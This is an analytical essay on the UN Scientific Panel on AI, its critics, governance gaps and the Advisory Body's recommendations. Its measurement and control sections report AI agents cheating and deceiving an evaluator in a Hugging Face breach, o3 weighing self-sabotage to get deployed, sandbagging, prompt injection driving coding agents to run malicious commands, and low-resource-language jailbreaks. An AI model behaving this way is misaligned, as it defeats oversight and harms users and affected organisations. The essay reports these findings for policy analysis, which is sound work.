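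The Panel has more influence through its choice of comparisons, aviation and nuclear power, which are among the most tightly licensed industries in the world. A brief that compared AI agents with ordinary commercial software, whose makers rarely need permission to release it, would have given governments much milder options. The comparison with dangerous industries is reasonable after a real breach, but someone who opposes licensing would not have picked it. A rule against recommendations cannot prevent this kind of steering, because every review has to compare its subject with something.

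### Interests and money

A week after the preliminary report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published the most detailed criticism of the Panel's independence, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They object that the Panel names its donors but does not disclose the amounts, any conditions, or the split between money and help in kind. The Panel also does not publish declarations of its members' interests. The researchers stress that none of this is evidence of capture, but they object that the public has to take the Panel's independence on trust.

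The Assembly required candidates to declare all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when they were nominated, and members must keep their declarations up to date. The resolution does not require these declarations to be published, but it does call for voluntary contributions to be "made public in the interest of full transparency". On any ordinary reading, a list of donors that omits the amounts does not meet that standard.

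In its defence, the Panel points out that members are UN "experts on mission", who promise not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. That promise does not address members' personal interests. A scientist who owns shares in an AI company, or hopes to work for one, could judge it leniently without being told to.

Other scientific bodies do more to manage conflicts of interest. The European Medicines Agency lets anyone search its experts' declarations, and the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps its declarations confidential but has a standing committee to review them. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to adopt the most open of these models and to have a committee that can exclude a member from a topic. They also want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no government's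 gift is tied to a particular piece of work. Publishing the declarations would be the easiest step, since members have already had to make them.

The critics disclose their own connections. Virginia Dignum sat on the Advisory Body that proposed the Panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network.

Their worry about governments is less well founded. They asked whether governments filter what the Panel writes, as happens with the climate panel's summary. In the preliminary report, the Panel already claimed full discretion over the content, and the September press release adds that the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings. Governments can still make their wishes known. The co-chairs met the Assembly on 19 June, twelve days before publication, and Bengio recalled many questions about the divide between countries that have advanced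 AI and those that don't. That divide is prominent in the report, but it would have been anyway, given where the Panel's members come from.

### Members from technology companies

Four of the 40 members work for large American technology companies. The preliminary report lists members' names and countries but not their employers. The Assembly allows at most two members per affiliation, which limits how many can come from one company but not how many can come from one industry.

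Ressa said at the launch that the private sector produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. A panel without anyone from industry would know less about how companies build and test those models.

The Panel works by consensus, so four members could soften a sentence by persistently objecting, even though the other 36 could outvote them. The published report shows little sign that the four did this to protect their employers. It warns about the concentration of power in a handful of companies and about developers who assess the safety of their own products. The stronger reason to publish members' employers and interests is that readers could then judge for themselves whether those interests influenced the text.

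### Disagreement and developers' evidence

The Panel describes its task as documenting scientific consensus and disagreements. Yet the preliminary report contains no dissenting notes and doesn't show which findings members disputed. Tucker and colleagues call this a "smoothed" consensus. They ask the Panel to set out competing positions and use standard terms for how confident it is in each.

They overstate the case slightly. They quote the disclaimer as noting that "no member endorses every point", but the Panel wrote only that it expects no member to do so. Several members may agree with all of it. The Panel also lists subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, including the effects of AI on jobs and economic growth. The September brief reports that experts are split over extinction.

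These passages describe what scientists in general don't know or don't agree on. They don't show where the 40 members disagreed with each other, which Britain had asked about in February and the Umeå group was still asking about in July. The panel could add a footnote when some members thought a finding was too strong. This would have little downside and would show governments where the negotiation had been hardest.

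Tucker and colleagues also accuse the Panel of treating evidence inconsistently. The Panel warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own models, but it relies on benchmark scores and estimates of how fast agents improve, many of which come from developers or organisations close to them. The charge is weaker for the estimates of agents' progress, which come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models but does not develop them. METR does, however, depend on developers for access to some of what it tests.

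The September brief has the same problem to a greater degree. Its main sources on the breach are disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and an investigation by METR. Hugging Face was the victim and had no obvious reason to flatter OpenAI, so the two companies' accounts provide some check on each other. METR's work is independent but narrow. OpenAI engaged METR, which made clear that its review would be brief and would answer a specific set of questions, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, so the review was not meant to be a full investigation of the root cause.

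The Panel did about as well as its powers allowed. It can't subpoena OpenAI's logs, and an official inquiry might never have come. When a reporter at the launch asked how to improve the evidence, Bengio said that society needs more research outside the companies that build AI. That is true, but it doesn't help someone reading the brief today. The Panel could label each important claim with who produced it and whether anyone else had checked it, as the Umeå group suggests when it asks how the Panel weighs the origin of its evidence.

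### Company failure or model behaviour

The sharpest dispute over the brief is about who was at fault. In October, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Panel had presented a company's negligence as a technical mystery. They say the system did exactly what OpenAI had built it to do, because a harmful shortcut becomes the logical route when agents are given a fixed goal, denied legitimate ways to reach it and left with weak rules. In their view, the Panel's focus on the agents' behaviour shifts the blame away from the people who built and deployed them.

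An earlier Tech Policy Press article, *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, made a similar criticism of the preliminary report. It argued that the Panel defines AI by what systems do and leaves out the people who design them to do it.

The Panel has addressed part of this. The press release lists overlooked cybersecurity first among the lessons. The brief explains that "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, and that this behaviour results from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". At the July launch, Bengio said that people develop AI under society's rules and incentives, which they can change.

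The critics' account of the breach is also closer to the Panel's than they admit. An agent that takes a harmful shortcut because its training rewards results is a standard example of misalignment. OpenAI can be to blame for a misaligned system, but engineers still have to find out why the system misbehaved. Both the network and the training needed fixing, because agents with the same training would have kept looking for ways around the rules on a secured network, and a change in training alone would have left the network just as vulnerable to the next mistake.

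The objection to the brief's language is stronger. Despite the disclaimer, the Panel writes that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the benefit of the group. "Willingly" adds a motive that nobody observed. Tucker and colleagues think the agents' written reasoning reflects only what text is plausible given their training, and they warn against reading intention into it. They go too far if they mean that such text has no value as evidence. The agents sent messages across runs that were supposed to stay separate, and those messages were part of how the incident unfolded, whether or not there was any intention behind them. The Panel could have omitted "willingly" and reported what the agents wrote and what they did next.

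The critics and the Panel have different scales of harm in mind when they discuss remedies. The critics argue that corporate liability is already reason enough to act, without relying on contested claims about catastrophe. They are probably right about the Hugging Face breach, because the victim and the company are identifiable and a court would not need a theory of misalignment to hear the case. The Panel's doubts about liability apply to harm that spreads across many firms and borders, or that exceeds what any one company could pay, for which a lawsuit after the event would be a poor remedy.

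The critics also asked why the Panel had chosen this incident, and AI agents, for its first brief. In July it had listed the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments as possible subjects, but it covered the breach first. The Assembly allows the Panel to choose its own subjects, and a brief published months later would have been less useful to governments already responding. China had suggested a different priority on the day the Assembly appointed the members, urging the Panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue.

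## The governance gaps the scientific assessments describe

The Safety Report of February 2026 and the Panel's preliminary report of July 2026 describe much the same gaps in governance. Tests lag behind the models, and developers hold data that outsiders need. Nobody can reliably control AI agents. Few rules are binding, most governments cannot evaluate a frontier model, and there is little evidence about which measures work.

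This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites the Safety Report for several of its governance findings, including that assurance of safety largely depends on "developer goodwill". Besides Bengio, the two projects share Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, Panel members who were senior advisers to the Safety Report. When both documents describe a gap, they are often relying on the same evidence. Their wording differs, though, and the Panel's is usually firmer.

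### Measurement

The best models' score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95% in 2026. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the top score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Once every leading model passes a test, evaluators can no longer use it to tell which model is more capable. They are moving to tests in which a model must complete a task in a working computer environment. The Panel notes that these tests cost more to build than a set of questions and that few organisations have invested enough in them.

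Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how a model performs in tests and what it does in use. Harder tests would not close this gap. In one study they describe, language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models.

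Some models can also tell a test from real use. In one evaluation, testers told OpenAI's o3 that if it scored high on dangerous knowledge, they might remove that knowledge. Its written reasoning included the question of whether it should "purposely sabotage ourselves to get deployed". In other experiments, models did score lower than usual after researchers told them that high scores would restrict their release, a behavior known as sandbagging.

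Bengio and colleagues treat such findings cautiously, because behaviour in an experiment may not carry over to ordinary use. The Panel writes without qualification that AI models "are capable of active deception" and that people increasingly observe it in practice. It cites a 2024 survey, so newer evidence doesn't explain the stronger wording. The Hugging Face breach later supported the Panel's claim, because OpenAI's agents had deceived an evaluator.

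The Panel wants evaluators to test the deployed system, meaning the model together with its tools, environment and users. Bengio and colleagues disagree, describing field testing as a complement to testing the model. They do explain why a model's surroundings matter, citing three features: how critical the systems around it are, what it can reach, and what it has permission to do. For example, a model that answers customers' questions has few ways to copy itself, but the same model with a cloud computing account has several.

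The Panel's position is better in principle but harder to apply, because other firms build a single developer's model into thousands of products, too many for any regulator to test individually. A regulator would probably have to test a few typical set-ups before release and monitor the rest afterwards.

### Information

Developers know what data they trained a model on, which safety problems came up and how the model performed in internal tests. They have some good reasons to keep this to themselves, such as protecting trade secrets and making attacks harder. But secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material, and it keeps auditors from tracing a dangerous ability back to the data that produced it.

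Outsiders can't get around the secrecy by repeating the work, because it is too expensive. Bengio and colleagues report that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and that such costs have grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. Companies also use more capable models internally than the ones they sell, so a regulator who examines only released products is always somewhat behind.

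The February text says policymakers "sometimes lack certain kinds of data". A later chapter says more bluntly that their access to information about developers' testing and monitoring is limited. The Panel goes further, finding that government experts mostly receive what developers choose to share, though it acknowledges that the law already requires some disclosures.

Information is also scarce after a model is released. There is no common standard for analysing how people use a model while protecting their privacy, and developers of downloadable models may not see how people use them at all. Outside scrutiny has support in China as well as among Western critics of the industry. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a favourable commentary, calls for more third-party assessment and a unified channel for reporting incidents,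 on the grounds that companies' self-assessments are far from enough once agents act in the real world.

### A release decision, step by step

Bengio and colleagues reported in the second key update that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could not rule out that their new models might help a novice make a biological weapon. Each company, rather than a regulator, decided to release its models with stronger safeguards.

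| What the regulator needs to know | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly will people be able to use? | The developer's published description of the model | In most countries, a duty to describe the tools and permissions that come with it |
| How much could it help a novice? | Capability tests, and attempts by experts to draw out dangerous answers | The full test records, and assurance that the model did its best |
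| Will the safeguards hold? | Tests against known attacks | A method that covers attacks nobody has tried yet |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | The developer's own threshold | An outside body that can check the decision |
| Could anyone reverse a mistake? | Monitoring and closed accounts, if the developer runs the model itself | Any way to recall a model that people have downloaded |

If the developer reports that the model failed most steps of a test on making a pathogen, the regulator would need more than the score. It would want to read the model's written reasoning, because o3's remark about sabotage appeared there and would not have shown up in a score. It would also want to know how hard the testers had tried. Bengio and colleagues warn that a team's failure to find a danger doesn't show that the risk is low, and that the result depends on who is on the team, how many rounds of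 attack they attempt and which tools the model has. A disclosure law could require the developer to provide both the reasoning and these details of the testing.

No law could establish whether a model that behaved well in testing will behave well with the public. Researchers hope to find out by examining the model's internal computations, for example with a program that uses them to estimate whether the model is being honest. Such programs are not yet reliable, and outsiders can check a closed model this way only if its developer gives them deeper access than usual.

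Even a fully informed regulator would have to decide how much risk to accept. Safety rules in aviation and nuclear power commonly contain explicit numerical limits, but AI developers' frameworks usually do not. Bengio and colleagues found "no established mechanism" for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

Governments could close this gap sooner than the others, because doing so requires a legal power and a competent office, not a scientific discovery. Because its tests would be unreliable, the office would sometimes hold back a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. But companies already make both kinds of mistake, and nobody outside them reviews their reasoning.

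### Control of agents

Many rules for automated systems call for human oversight. The Panel objects that nobody has yet turned oversight into a measurable requirement with concrete expectations for intervention, reversibility and accountability.

Suppose, for example, that the law tells a bank to keep its payment agent under human oversight. The bank could comply by having one tired employee approve a thousand payments a day. A measurable rule might require that staff can stop the agent within ten seconds, that the bank can reverse any payment within a day, and that a named manager answers for losses. An inspector could quickly test all three. The Panel proposes no such numbers, but it notes that having a person review the end of a process, or every step, doesn't automatically improve the outcome. It would rather have people handle uncertain cases and those that call for ethical judgement.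 Bengio and colleagues add that people tend to trust a machine's output too readily and work more slowly than the machine does.

The Panel is inconsistent on whether reliable methods of control exist. Its executive summary describes them as "lacking", while a later chapter calls them "underdeveloped". The Safety Report fits "underdeveloped" better, because it lists many methods and the limits of each. Developers can monitor an agent's written reasoning for signs of a harmful plan, but a model that has learned in training to write innocent-looking reasoning may still misbehave. They can also confine an agent to a closed environment, but then it can't do some of the work they built it for.

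An agent with no harmful goal can also do damage if someone takes it over. In one set of tests the Panel cites, attackers hid instructions in documents and code that AI coding agents would read, and got the agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

The two assessments differ most on what this implies. In February, Bengio and colleagues judged the evidence insufficient to determine whether today's capabilities would grow into a risk of losing control, and thought it hard to say at what point a model would warrant mandatory precautions. In July the Panel called agents a step change that "demands action". Xinhua quoted Bengio as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Scientists cannot guarantee that of many technologies, so the more telling comparison is with industries whose engineers can at least state how often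 a system fails. Computer scientists cannot yet give a robust figure for how often AI systems show specific harmful behaviours.

By September the wording was stronger still, and the Panel said in its press release on the breach that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". One breach, in which people had neglected ordinary cybersecurity, is weak evidence for such a general claim. The Panel raised a better question in the same text when it asked whether today's safeguards will still work once agents can understand them and plan around them.

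### Legal force

Twelve companies published or updated Frontier AI Safety Frameworks in 2025, describing how they plan to manage serious risks as their models improve. Many of their promises are conditional. For example, a developer might promise to add security measures and monitor use more closely if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon.

The frameworks have had some effect, as the extra safeguards of 2025 show, but each company writes its own thresholds and judges whether it has reached them. Meta's framework rules out release at its "high" risk level and stops development at "critical". NVIDIA requires an independent committee to approve any model with the top risk score, and gives its own AI ethics committee as an example. Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits of whether companies keep to their frameworks, and they cite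 a study that found companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. None of the twelve frameworks they compare comes from a Chinese developer, although 17 Chinese companies made separate safety pledges in December 2024.

The assessments attribute the weakness of voluntary measures to economic incentives. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Much of the harm also falls on third parties, such as people whose faces appear in fake intimate images, and costs the company little. A binding rule would help with the competitive pressure by holding rivals to the same delay, at least within one country.

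The February report describes risk management as "largely voluntary", with a few jurisdictions starting to turn parts of it into law, and names the EU, South Korea and California. The Panel is harsher about the laws themselves and writes that some countries have adopted "fundamentally contradictory rules", but it gives no example. Rules contradict each other only if a company cannot obey both. Most national AI laws probably differ in strictness, which a company can handle by following the strictest.

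### Capacity

The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China 15% and the rest of the world 10%. The Panel also reports that in 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and all others 13. China thus produced about a third of the models with 15% of the counted computing power. Either the count misses some Chinese machines or computing power is only a rough measure of what a country can do.

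It is an even rougher measure of whether a government can assess a model, which depends more on skilled people and access than on a giant data centre. Britain is part of the 10%, yet its AI Security Institute tests frontier models. The more serious finding is therefore the Panel's statement that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise for such assessments. The Panel doesn't count the countries that have this expertise, so "most" is a judgement, though a very plausible one.

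Bengio and colleagues make a more limited claim, that "some institutions" struggle to build enough technical capacity. Their concern about concentration is also different. They worry that if hospitals, banks and schools all rely on a few models, one fault can affect them all at once, whereas the Panel worries more that a country dependent on foreign models may lose practical control over their safeguards.

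Countries can't simply borrow another government's tests, because tests run in English miss failures that occur in other languages. Models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training text, and a request for bomb-making instructions that a model would refuse in English has sometimes succeeded in Swahili. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned smallpox into syphilis and intravenous antibiotics into "intravenous insecticides".

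This gap looks easier to narrow in the Panel's November brief than in the computing figures. According to UNIN's summary, building frontier models is only one of several routes to AI capacity, and countries can check how systems perform locally with test sets developed with native speakers. This kind of testing costs far less than a supercomputer.

McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, doubts that more local infrastructure would make countries less dependent. A domestic firm can build a local data centre and still rely on NVIDIA chips, Microsoft or Amazon cloud services and OpenAI models. He has the same doubt about the UN Secretary-General's proposed Global Fund on AI if large technology companies supply its money or equipment. The Panel itself makes much of the first point, so his complaint is mainly that it still suggests investment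 as a response. He is right that access and control are different goals. But a country that mainly needs to test foreign models before its hospitals use them can gain a good deal from local capacity without owning the whole supply chain.

### Effectiveness

The Panel counts more than 40 types of governance instrument, and the number of individual laws, standards and company codes must be far larger. Few come with evidence of results. Some have no means of measurement, while others record only inputs. For example, a ministry might record that it trained 5,000 officials in AI safety without finding out whether they kept more faulty systems from reaching the public. The Panel warns that without evidence of results, governance risks becoming "symbolic".

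Bengio and colleagues also find little evidence that current practices reduce risk. They say too few organisations report incidents or monitor their systems to provide a baseline for measuring improvement. They consider it too early to assess in detail what the new legal requirements have achieved.

The Panel calls existing instruments "insufficient" and cites the Safety Report for this, although that report withheld judgement on the newest laws. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the Panel's own finding that hardly anyone has measured whether the instruments work, which leaves little basis for saying that they don't. The Panel could have defended the narrower claim that existing instruments leave some activities uncovered, which it can establish by reading them.

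### The objection about existing law

Tucker and colleagues pointed out this weakness in July, in an article on the Panel's independence. They asked why the Panel dwells on the inadequacy of governance frameworks instead of building on instruments already in operation, such as the EU AI Act, UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, and China's binding rules on algorithms and generative AI.

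They fear that governments told that existing law is unfit for frontier models will improvise. They cite June 2026, when the US Department of Commerce used an export-control directive to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide. No statutory process governed the order or the government's reversal of it 18 days later.

The critics are right that the Panel pays little attention to existing law. Its main text names none of the four instruments. It mentions that providers of high-risk systems in the EU will have to report serious incidents, but its governance chapter lists summits, standards bodies and an industry forum without naming any AI statute. The Safety Report names three, although its subject is narrower.

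The criticism that the Panel treats existing law as unfit is less fair. The Panel writes that "most instruments needed already exist" and that the open question is how to apply them. It reports that existing medical regulation can accommodate AI built for a specific diagnosis, and it cites an analysis of more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities as the basis for a practical way to assess effects on human rights. It does say that institutions built to oversee static models and software with a person in the loop are a poor fit for agents. The events at Hugging Face gave that narrower claim some support.

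The critics' examples also vary in legal force. The UNESCO text is not legally binding, and the Convention binds only the states that ratify it. The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk uses. China's rules do bind companies, but the critics offer no evidence that these rules have reduced harm, which is the kind of evidence the Panel finds lacking.

The June order came before the Panel published anything, so the Panel's report cannot have prompted it. The episode still illustrates what happens when no statute specifies who may stop a model, on what evidence and for how long. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release would also need those rules set in advance.

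## The UN Advisory Body's seven recommendations and their fate

The Advisory Body's final report of 19 September 2024, *Governing AI for Humanity*, made seven recommendations to governments and the UN, including proposals for what became the Panel and the Dialogue. The Panel's mandate, unlike the Advisory Body's, bars it from telling governments how to close the gaps it describes.

The Advisory Body's members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity. They consulted more than 2,000 people and reviewed over 250 written submissions, according to the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024). The Advisory Body called the result a majority consensus in a disclaimer that the Panel later reused, including its mistaken use of the word "unilateral".

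### What the Advisory Body thought was wrong

By 2024 governments, companies and international bodies had adopted hundreds of guides, frameworks and principles on AI. The Advisory Body objected that none was both global and comprehensive. It described three gaps: many countries had no part in the main initiatives, the initiatives were poorly coordinated with one another, and commitments often had no practical effect.

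The Advisory Body's evidence for the gap in representation was that 118 countries took part in none of the seven AI governance initiatives it checked. These were the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, ministerial statements by the G7 and the Global Partnership on AI, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The 118 included 48 of 54 African states, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Eastern Europe had one, and the group of Western states had none.

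The choice of initiatives shaped the totals. One of the seven was a G7 statement, so only G7 members could have belonged to all seven, and all of them did. The count also leaves out UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024. It therefore covers only initiatives outside the UN, which suited a report that argued for a bigger UN role. The figure of 118 is not the number of countries with no part in any international agreement on AI.

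### Seven institutions and no new limits

None of the seven recommendations would have restricted what a developer may build or release. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI considered proposing an international AI agency and decided against it for the time being, partly because large international institutions are hard to create. It added that this could change if the risks became more acute and that monitoring, verification and enforcement might then be needed. It did not specify how acute the risks would have to be, so nobody can say whether the Hugging Face breach is enough.

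| Recommendation | What the Advisory Body wanted | What came of it | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scientific panel | Annual reports, quarterly digests on development topics, and extra reports on new risks | The Panel, with annual reports and occasional briefs | Carried out |
| 2. Policy dialogue | Two meetings a year, at which states could also share serious AI incidents | The Dialogue, once a year, with no stated role in sharing incidents | Carried out in part |
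| 3. Standards exchange | A register of definitions and standards for evaluating AI, and a forum to find what is missing | A call on standards bodies to work together | Accepted without action |
| 4. Capacity network | Linked training centres that share experts, computing power and data | Encouragement to UN agencies to use existing mechanisms | Accepted without action |
| 5. Global fund | Public and private money and equipment for countries that lack them | A request for financing options, and a proposal | Accepted without action |
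| 6. Data framework | Common principles for training data, and model agreements for sharing it | A call for cooperation on representative data sets | Accepted without action |
| 7. AI office | A small office reporting to the Secretary-General | A UN office for digital technology in general | Carried out in part |

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, three days after the report came out, so the published report can hardly have influenced them. Negotiators more likely drew on the Advisory Body's interim report of December 2023 and its briefings to governments. The Compact mentions the recommendation for a global fund, so they knew of at least that proposal beforehand.

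Slides from late 2024 by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI match its proposals to the Compact. World leaders committed to the panel and the dialogue, but for the fund they only asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity. IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance* (2025) mentions a report by the Secretary-General on such options. In 2026 the fund was still a proposal.

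The Panel earns the top grade even though it publishes no quarterly digests, because it can cover the same topics in its briefs. The Advisory Body also recommended an AI office, and leaders asked for a proposal that would build on the existing staff of the Secretary-General's technology envoy. The envoy's office became the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies on 1 January 2025 (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). It is not an AI office, but it does much of what the Advisory Body wanted because it coordinates digital policy across the UN, including policy on AI.

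The grades for the standards exchange, the capacity network and the data framework are provisional, because they reflect what governments agreed in 2024 and 2025, and individual UN agencies may have built something similar since under their own mandates. The network's grade is also generous, because governments endorsed capacity-building in general, but the slides don't list any passage of the Compact that takes up the network.

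Governments set up a group of experts, an annual meeting and an office that largely existed already. They postponed the proposed fund, which needed new money, and turned the proposals on standards and data into calls for others to cooperate.

### Five months of bargaining

The Compact gave few details about how the Panel and the Dialogue would work, so the General Assembly had to settle them in a resolution. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations and produced a first draft and four revisions between March and August 2025. The changes between drafts show what governments gave up.

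Developing and richer countries disagreed most about how close governments should be to the scientists, according to an article for the Council on Foreign Relations by Tony Oweke, who took part for the developing countries. His side wanted a limited channel for governments to give the Panel administrative guidance, and a larger role in nominating experts. The richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

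The first draft, of 19 March, would have paired 20 experts chosen by the Secretary-General with a 40-member advisory committee elected by the General Assembly, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. The revision of 15 May moved further towards the developing countries' position. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) describes a new "Plenary on AI" under the General Assembly, which would meet twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and give it input. The plenary would also elect, from government nominees, half of the 20-member committee that appointed the Panel. The next draft, of 4 June, dropped both the plenary and the committee.

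*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) made the fullest case for a government link during the talks. It proposed a council of 40 elected member states that would approve both the experts and the annual report. Morse, Trager and Lall argued that governments are more likely to use findings they have supported. Two thirds of the council could make a decision, to avoid the deadlocks of the UN climate panel, which works by consensus. Any single state could add a footnote of dissent.

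That rule would have stopped one government from holding up a report, but not a determined group. With all 40 states voting, 27 could have rewritten a passage against the scientists' wishes, and 14 could have withheld approval of the whole report. The richer countries' fear was therefore reasonable, but so was the developing countries' argument about influence, because a government finds it easier to ignore a report it had no part in.

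In the end, they kept little beyond the twice-yearly exchange with the co-chairs and the right to have their nominations considered. The UN General Assembly's draft of 17 July omitted the clause on nominations, but the final text restored it.

Governments agreed that the Panel should be independent of large technology companies, and they strengthened the text on this during drafting. The draft of 4 June only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, while the UN General Assembly's draft three weeks later required them to. Governments also wanted to protect the Panel from the UN itself. Oweke writes that UN agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations, and that governments were unwilling to give the Panel's secretariat to the new digital office. They asked for support from across the UN system instead. This formally weakened the seventh recommendation too, because the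 Advisory Body had wanted its AI office to support the panel, though in practice the digital office still coordinates the secretariat.

Oweke calls the final resolution "vague" and attributes this to political expediency. The resolution's most important omission is a process for setting the Panel's rules of procedure. At the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, a plenary of member states decides how to handle conflicts of interest and how to prepare and approve reports. Negotiators dropped the plenary for the AI Panel and did not assign these decisions to anyone else. This gap led to some of the later criticism of the Panel for not publishing members' interests or explaining how it reaches consensus.

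### A weaker result for the Dialogue

Negotiators also reduced what the Dialogue could produce. Under the May draft, its co-chairs would have prepared a declaration for the General Assembly to adopt. The late June draft called for a separate Assembly resolution on AI governance, and the July draft called for a negotiated declaration. The final text calls only for consultations "to agree on common understandings on priority areas". CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes this as the most significant change from the July draft and reports that the idea of a resolution had been contentious.

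The loss is smaller than it looks, because Assembly resolutions of this kind don't bind states either. But governments negotiate a resolution word by word, and each must decide whether to accept the result, which forces them to reveal where they disagree. "Common understandings" can be loose enough to leave those disagreements hidden.

### The military exclusion

The exclusion of military AI applies to the Dialogue as well as the Panel. The draft of 4 June already described the Compact's commitments as non-military. The negotiators made the limit more explicit with each later draft, until it covered both the resolution and the activities of the two bodies.

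The Advisory Body had separated civilian and military AI less strictly. It wanted the UN office to focus on civilian uses, but it also named autonomous weapons among its concerns and suggested that the UN's disarmament office could contribute to the policy dialogue. General-purpose AI is hard to classify as civilian or military, because the same model can help a company find flaws in its own network and help an army attack someone else's.

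Despite the exclusion of military AI, Secretary-General António Guterres renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons when he opened the Dialogue. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that the sessions that followed largely left out the use of AI in war and in domestic surveillance. The exclusion explains why war was left out, but not surveillance by police or other civilian authorities, which falls within the Dialogue's mandate on human rights.

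### Two days in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The co-chairs counted more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. All 193 UN members were invited, but neither count supports the common statement that all of them took part.

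The co-chairs had spent six months on consultations, which drew over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The most likely reason is that most UN members neither build frontier models nor have the staff to test them. These governments can do little about safety until they have people who understand the systems, whereas most civil-society groups and researchers who write to the UN about AI already have that knowledge.

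The submissions came from whoever chose to write, so they are not a representative sample of opinion. It would still be wrong to dismiss the concern with safety as Western without more evidence. Aneja and Gupta note that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, though that share includes governments.

They object to putting capacity first on different grounds, arguing that it assumes more AI is good for poor countries. They would rather ask who profits from AI's spread and whether it works in development projects at all. These are fair questions about any particular project, but they are weaker as an argument against building capacity, because a ministry needs trained staff to turn down a bad system as much as to run a good one.

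In the European Union's speech *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), Roberto Viola of the European Commission defended the Panel, saying that political debate on AI was outpacing the evidence and that the Panel had to work free of external pressure. He warned of a race to the bottom in which countries pursue technology regardless of the consequences. He presented the EU's risk-based law as experience to share rather than a model for the world, and he asked for no binding commitments.

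The American speaker was Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office. Tanner and colleagues summarise her themes as adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. Aneja and Gupta write of "the absence of the United States", which is too strong, although they also describe the country as peripheral. Sending an adviser to a meeting with 60 ministers did signal low priority, but rank is a rough guide, since the EU also sent an official.

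The co-chairs' summary, published in September, describes four areas of "emerging convergence". The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the first two as the views that AI holds promise if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access, and that divides in computing power, data and skills still determine who benefits. Few governments would dispute either point, and none had to take a position, because the co-chairs, two ambassadors, wrote the summary and nobody voted on it. The summary is more informative where it acknowledges that views differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

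### China's organisation

At China's annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, less than two weeks after the Dialogue, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Tanner and colleagues. The organization's provisional seat is Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it at the 2025 conference, and President Xi Jinping promoted it later that year at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies, where the United States skipped the leaders' session.

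Chinese officials describe it as a platform for countries to deepen cooperation on innovation. Tanner and colleagues see a larger aim of building an alternative institutional structure for AI governance and presenting China as the champion of multilateral cooperation. Both accounts can be true. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that countries without their own AI industry often have to choose between proprietary American systems and Chinese models that anyone can download, so China can offer partners something they want. An organisation based in Shanghai also gives China more say over the agenda than it has at the UN, where it is one of 193 members.

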